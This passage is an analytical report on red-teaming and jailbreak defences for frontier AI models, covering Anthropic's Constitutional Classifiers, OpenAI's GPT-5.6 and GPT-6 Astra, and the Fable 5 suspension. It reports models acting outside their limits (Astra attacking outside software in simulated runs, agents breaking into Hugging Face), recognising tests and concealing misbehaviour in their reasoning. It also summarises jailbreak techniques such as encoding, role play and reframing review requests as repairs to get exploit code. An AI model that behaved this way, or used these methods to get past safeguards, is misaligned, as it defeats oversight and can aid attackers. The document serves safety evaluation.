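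| Most dangerous biology | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Biology with both harmful and legitimate uses | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Cybersecurity, from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Three of the four scores rose. But the August card has no score for harmless biology requests, so the new version may simply refuse more.

OpenAI kept the July safeguards and reports no new search for universal jailbreaks, so the 700,000 GPU hours are evidence about the July system. How well that evidence applies to the August system depends partly on the classifiers that read the network's activity. OpenAI said in July that it trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, but it doesn't say in the August card whether it retrained them for the new Sol.

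OpenAI released the new Sol even though it did worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm. According to the update, 90.1% of the new model's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the old one, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI went ahead because it had seen no increase in bad replies in online experiments. That judgement may have been right, since the simulated conversations are meant to be unusually hard, but outsiders can't check it without the data from the online experiments.

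### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a longer record of a single defence, describes classifiers that the company built to stop universal jailbreaks, particularly those used to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The work begins with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help write many requests and replies for each category. It then varies these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains one classifier on them to check what the user sends and another to check what the model writes. To reduce over-refusal, the training data also includes harmless questions written by a contractor.

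When someone finds a gap, Anthropic can repair it quickly by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. But the rewritten examples imitate jailbreaks that Anthropic already knows about, so the classifiers may still miss a new style of attack on a subject that the rules cover well.

### The private bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a private bug bounty. It offered participants up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

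The prototype, however, refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. Anthropic built a version that needed less and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, some of them designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

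The fall in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% is a fair measure of what the classifiers added, because Anthropic ran the same model with and without them. But the evidence for this practical version came from an automated test using static attacks, whereas people had spent two months attacking the compute-heavy prototype.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then let the public attack a version of the practical system from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who got past at least one question. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

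Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close to one, but had to supply parts of an answer to pass the last question. The successful methods included encoded text, role play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, all familiar kinds of attack. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

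The results of the bounty and the challenge are compatible, although they seem opposite. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in a 3,000-hour bounty 44% of the time. The systems and questions also differed, so the challenge doesn't show that the cheaper version was weaker than the prototype.

Anthropic points out that participants in the challenge had advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and repair any gaps those people found. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

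The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently on a second run. Participants usually resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had stopped one question short.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found a weakness in systems that judge a reply without the conversation around it. If a user has the model replace dangerous words with harmless ones, for example, the reply may look innocent on its own. The new version uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together.

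Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so a lighter one screens all the traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. Anthropic also added linear probes, very simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity. They need little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 also use internal activity.

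*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the finished system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses a fortieth of the computing power of the basic exchange classifier. That saving isn't measured against the 2025 system, so it can't be compared with the earlier 23.7%. Another version of the abstract gives a 5.4-fold saving, so the figure probably depends on which design Anthropic was describing.

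In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Even if the rate were still one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The new version may well be harder to break, but its lower cost and low refusal rate are better established.

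Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack technique in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The technique got past Constitutional Classifiers but triggered many flags in the process, which is a good argument for monitoring patterns across requests as well as judging each request alone.

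### What the records for GPT-6 Astra add

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. The table compares the main disclosures about Astra with those about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's classifiers.

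| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack effort | Over 700,000 GPU hours, and over a month of outside testing | 15 attempts per scenario in Gray Swan's test | About 3,000, 3,700 and 1,700 hours of testing |
| Outside attackers | Four private organisations and UK AISI | External testers, including Gray Swan | Bounty participants and the public |
| Attack success | Best jailbreak fell from 10% of tasks to 0% after repair | 8.5% in Gray Swan's test, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 86% without classifiers |
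| Over-refusal | Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests | Fewer needless refusals overall, but extra friction in cybersecurity | Up 0.38 points in 2025; 0.05% of traffic refused in 2026 |
| Effect on release | Most sensitive capabilities kept for vetted users | Parts delayed, and advanced cybersecurity work limited to a few testers | Prototype needed changes before it was practical |

The success rates in the table can't be ranked against each other because they come from different kinds of comparison. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are for a single jailbreak before and after a repair, while its figures for Astra compare two models that differ in many ways. Anthropic's figures compare results with the classifiers on and off, with nothing else changed.

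OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Part of that gap may come from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to break earlier GPT models. Any new model is likely to do better than its predecessors on attacks selected because they beat those predecessors. Jain and colleagues found that a third of successful attacks failed on replay even when nobody had repaired the model.

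Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI also tested Astra with held-out attackers that adapt over a conversation. A model fails that test if any attempt succeeds. Astra did better on it than earlier models.

The measured improvement in resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the attacker. Indirect injections by GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol and 0.21% on Astra, about an 18-fold reduction. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach in training Astra. In Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from its contests earlier in 2026, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, that would be about a 3.5-fold reduction per attempt.

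Astra is more robust by either measure, but the improvement is much larger against the kind of attacker it trained with, as it was for Paulus and colleagues' defenders. Other differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. Gray Swan's attacks were also static, because they predate Astra.

Astra's release is the clearest case here of a developer slowing down, though adversarial testing was only one cause. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It delayed other parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards that a Critical model requires. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It imposed these restrictions mainly because of what Astra could do, and it doesn't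 say that a particular jailbreak delayed the launch.

### Reading the before-and-after figures

None of these records includes results for a version of the same model that didn't go through the rounds of attack and repair. Anthropic's test with and without classifiers shows that the classifiers work, but it can't show how much the bounty or the challenge improved them.

The Constitutional Classifiers prototype, trained on written rules and synthetic data, withstood two months of human attacks. This seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that defences need repeated rounds of attack and repair, because Anthropic built known jailbreak styles into the training data, and Haize Labs, Gray Swan and UK AISI also attacked other prototypes. The record fits the claim better after the prototype stage, when Anthropic found a weakness in how the classifiers judged replies and changed the design.

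Replaying old attacks also doesn't show whether a model resists new ones. OpenAI checked that Astra still resisted the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, but AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had blocked the old ones. A more informative record would give how long the same experts, with the same access, took to find a new jailbreak in each round.

Developers also change their tests between releases. OpenAI dropped two older sets of prompt injections from Astra's card because recent models had saturated them. Sol had scored 91% on the harder set in July, which left some room for improvement. Replacing easy tests with harder ones is sensible, but readers can follow progress only if the developer runs both for at least one release.

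### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user. Developers look for signs of this awareness in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored "metagaming". The company found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, which examine the model's own conduct.

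Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported the opposite. In its tests, Sol mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be just as aware but reveal it less. In about 70% of samples from one test, Sol's guess about the test's purpose was completely wrong.

OpenAI reports that Astra recognised Apollo's tests as tests 41.1% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. These rates evidently depend on the tests and settings, since GPT-5.5's was 43% in another report. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it recognised the tests and how little time Apollo had.

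Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets weren't real, the test would exaggerate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents other models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their limits.

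Most of this evidence comes from tests of what models do on their own initiative, so it is unclear how far it applies to jailbreak tests. A model that recognises a jailbreak test might refuse more often than it would in ordinary use. This probably matters less for a separate safeguard classifier, which only labels text. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour.

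OpenAI's main alternative is to make the test resemble real use. In a deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Sol showed almost no metagaming in these simulations. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, and the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates.

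It is harder to make the simulation convincing when the model uses tools, because another model has to invent the tools' results. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced suspicion of being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

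Past conversations are good for estimating how often ordinary users will receive a harmful reply, but much less useful for testing whether a model can resist a determined attacker. Few users are skilled attackers, and their recorded messages can't be adapted when the new model refuses.

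## Attacks on models after release

After release, a model faces attackers whom the developer didn't choose and who have no duty to report what they find. Successful attacks can show what earlier tests missed, but they are a poor guide to how often the model fails, because only some become public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because Mythos was the first model to complete both of the test ranges UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations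 and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Fable stayed online for three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer whose script called Fable about once a minute, recorded that the calls stopped working at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

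The government had learned of a jailbreak from a trusted partner. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon and reports the government's claim that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

The fullest outside account of the jailbreak is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The Amazon researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She writes that Fable refused to review this code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

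A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a request for repairs to locate weaknesses. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The code may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since checking a patch often means trying the attack it should stop.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other models could do the same work. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These comparisons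 are the best evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran them itself while its product was under suspicion.

### Two threat models

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic thinks a jailbreak matters to the extent that it gives an attacker abilities that other tools don't.

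After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
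| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the last two groups, but the exploit is harder to place. Although Anthropic describes the whole episode as routine defensive work, its list puts exploit development in the second group, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So it seems the classifiers should have stopped at least one of the results, even if a weaker model could have produced it. The list describes how the classifiers were meant to behave after the dispute, so it doesn't show where Anthropic had drawn the line before launch.

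The tests before release did not cover this jailbreak well enough to stop it, and they did not rule out similar ones. Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak and had warned at launch that narrow ones would exist. Anthropic does not say whether any tester had asked for repairs instead of a review.

Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak can't rule one out. When Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable, the public had been able to use the model for only three days.

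A simple change of request was enough to get both models withdrawn, and it worked because the new request looked like legitimate work. This case therefore gives little support to the claim that the most important attacks come from repeated rounds. The attack was easy to foresee, so the threat model wasn't outdated in the usual sense, but a classifier can't block the attack without also blocking people who want to repair their software.

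### What outside researchers made of it

Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, and nearly 150 by the next day, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos points out that Fable couldn't search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs on request, and that Amazon hadn't claimed it could.

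The 150 signatures show how much defenders valued the model, but they aren't independent reviews of the jailbreak. Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to read the report, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it and that her colleagues had signed without seeing it. Her technical account agrees with the company's, but a reviewer whom neither side had picked would have been more convincing.

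Some critics also doubted that the decision was purely technical. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Whatever its motives, the government's harsh response is weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

### What changed before access returned

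On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

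The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. An attacker also loses little from the fix, because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's comparison.

The fix also affects ordinary users, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. After the model returned, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power. Her prediction that any fix would make the model less useful for defence therefore seems partly right, although Anthropic hasn't said how many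 more false alarms there are.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, set up a team to watch around the clock for jailbreak reports, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

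If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the jailbreak that took two models offline would probably score 0. The scale would have given the company and the government a more specific question to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed. But a developer benefits from low scores for its own models, so someone else should run the comparison with existing tools. Scores also change as those tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021 but would score 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

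### Testing what a model can do

Part of the confusion over Fable came from mixing up two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how much of that ability an attacker can still reach with safeguards on. UK AISI's test ranges had shown that Mythos was good at hacking, and the Amazon report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards. Neither result showed that the gap gave access to the most dangerous abilities. To show that, someone would have had to repeat the capability test on Fable through the jailbreak. OpenAI did something similar when it measured how many hacking tasks GPT-5.6 could solve with its best jailbreak.

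The same distinction applies to the July 2026 incident that Willison called an "accidental cyberattack", in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity capability test. The break-in showed that the agents could attack a real company and that OpenAI's barriers between the test and the internet were too weak. Those are serious failures, but better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented them. The agents' safeguards were off for the test, and no outsider had jailbroken the agents or hidden instructions in their files, so the break-in isn't evidence that a released model's safeguards failed.

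### Counting attacks in use

Fable's case became public because a large company told the White House. Most claims about attacks on released models get much less scrutiny.

The security firm 0DIN provides one of the few counts. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks that the firm already knew about worked on three successive Anthropic models:

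| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 |

This suggests progress against old attacks. The fall may be partly due to the suspension, which cut 0DIN's testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak would allow, and a firm that collects jailbreaks benefits from showing that they still work. But this is a more direct check on Anthropic's tests than the Amazon report, because a static test with the same collection would have found all 11 before launch. Anthropic may not have had access to that collection.

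Other claims are harder to assess. A hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable's launch, but Anthropic told reporters that it wasn't real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim to have broken the repaired version within two days of its return, but described the reports as rumours. Assessing either claim means establishing whether the jailbreak produced something that the safeguards were meant to withhold, and a screenshot of a forbidden-looking answer is seldom enough to show that.

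People who attack models for profit have less reason to announce their successes. In *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), the security company ZeroFox reported discussions on criminal forums of alleged jailbreaks for several models, including Fable and Mythos. The posts it had found by 16 June show that people wanted such jailbreaks, but sellers on these forums may be offering ones that don't work.

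Prompt injections in actual use are harder still to count. Researchers can search public web pages for hidden instructions, but not private email, and finding an instruction doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. The victim may never notice a successful attack, because a good injection also stops the assistant from mentioning it. A web survey therefore counts attempts, while a list of confirmed incidents includes only the successes that somebody noticed and reported, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a success rate.

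For the same reason, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust. If each successful attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that none of three successful attacks did. A large number of reports can also make a model seem less robust than it is, because popular models attract more attackers and publicity.

### The developer's next move

Attackers don't always have the last move. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can respond after release too.

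One response is to ban accounts. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. With bans, the chance of at least one success rises from 9% with one account to 61% with ten. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to open and the developer can link accounts belonging to the same person.

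Monitoring across requests helps detect attacks that aren't visible in any single message. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a requirement it admits has hurt it with customers. When it finds a jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier without replacing the model. Its testers also keep attacking the model after launch, hoping to find new jailbreaks before attackers do.

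How much this helps depends on whether developers or attackers adapt faster. In the invented payoff table, the best fixed defence let through 25% of attacks, but a developer who kept switching between the two specialised defences never reached that defence. Suppose this developer needs one day to switch defences, and attackers need a week to find an attack that works again. Attacks then succeed 50% or 60% of the time on one day in eight and 5% of the time on the others. The average is about 11%, so fast repair can beat the best fixed defence. If attackers also need only a day, the average is 30%, and the fixed defence is better. Attackers who saved their old attacks might need even less time.

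These later measures also work better against some threats than others. A ban can interrupt a long hacking operation, but the developer can't take back a dangerous recipe that the model has already given someone. Bans are little use against indirect prompt injection. The attacker can email malicious instructions to an assistant's user without having an account with the developer, and banning the account involved would punish the victim. The developer can repair the model or limit what it can send, but the attacker may already have stolen the user's files.

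### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable off worldwide in less than five hours. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it. An attacker with a private copy has no account that can be banned, and nobody monitors his requests. He can read the model's parameters, search for a jailbreak for months, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

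The signatories of the open letter saw this as a reason not to restrict Fable. SC Media reports that they listed the open-source Kimi among the models that could do the same code review. Moussouris likewise argued that export controls can't restrict open-weight models, and she expected many of them to match Fable and Mythos within months. If she is right, safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers, and defenders benefit from the delay only if they can use the best models to repair their software.

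Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model, and testers have to assume that attackers have more control over it. Classifiers that run outside the model supplied most of the protection for Fable and GPT-5.6, but someone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave such classifiers out. Before publishing the model, the developer has to find out what it can do after a determined user has removed its refusals, and decide whether that is acceptable.
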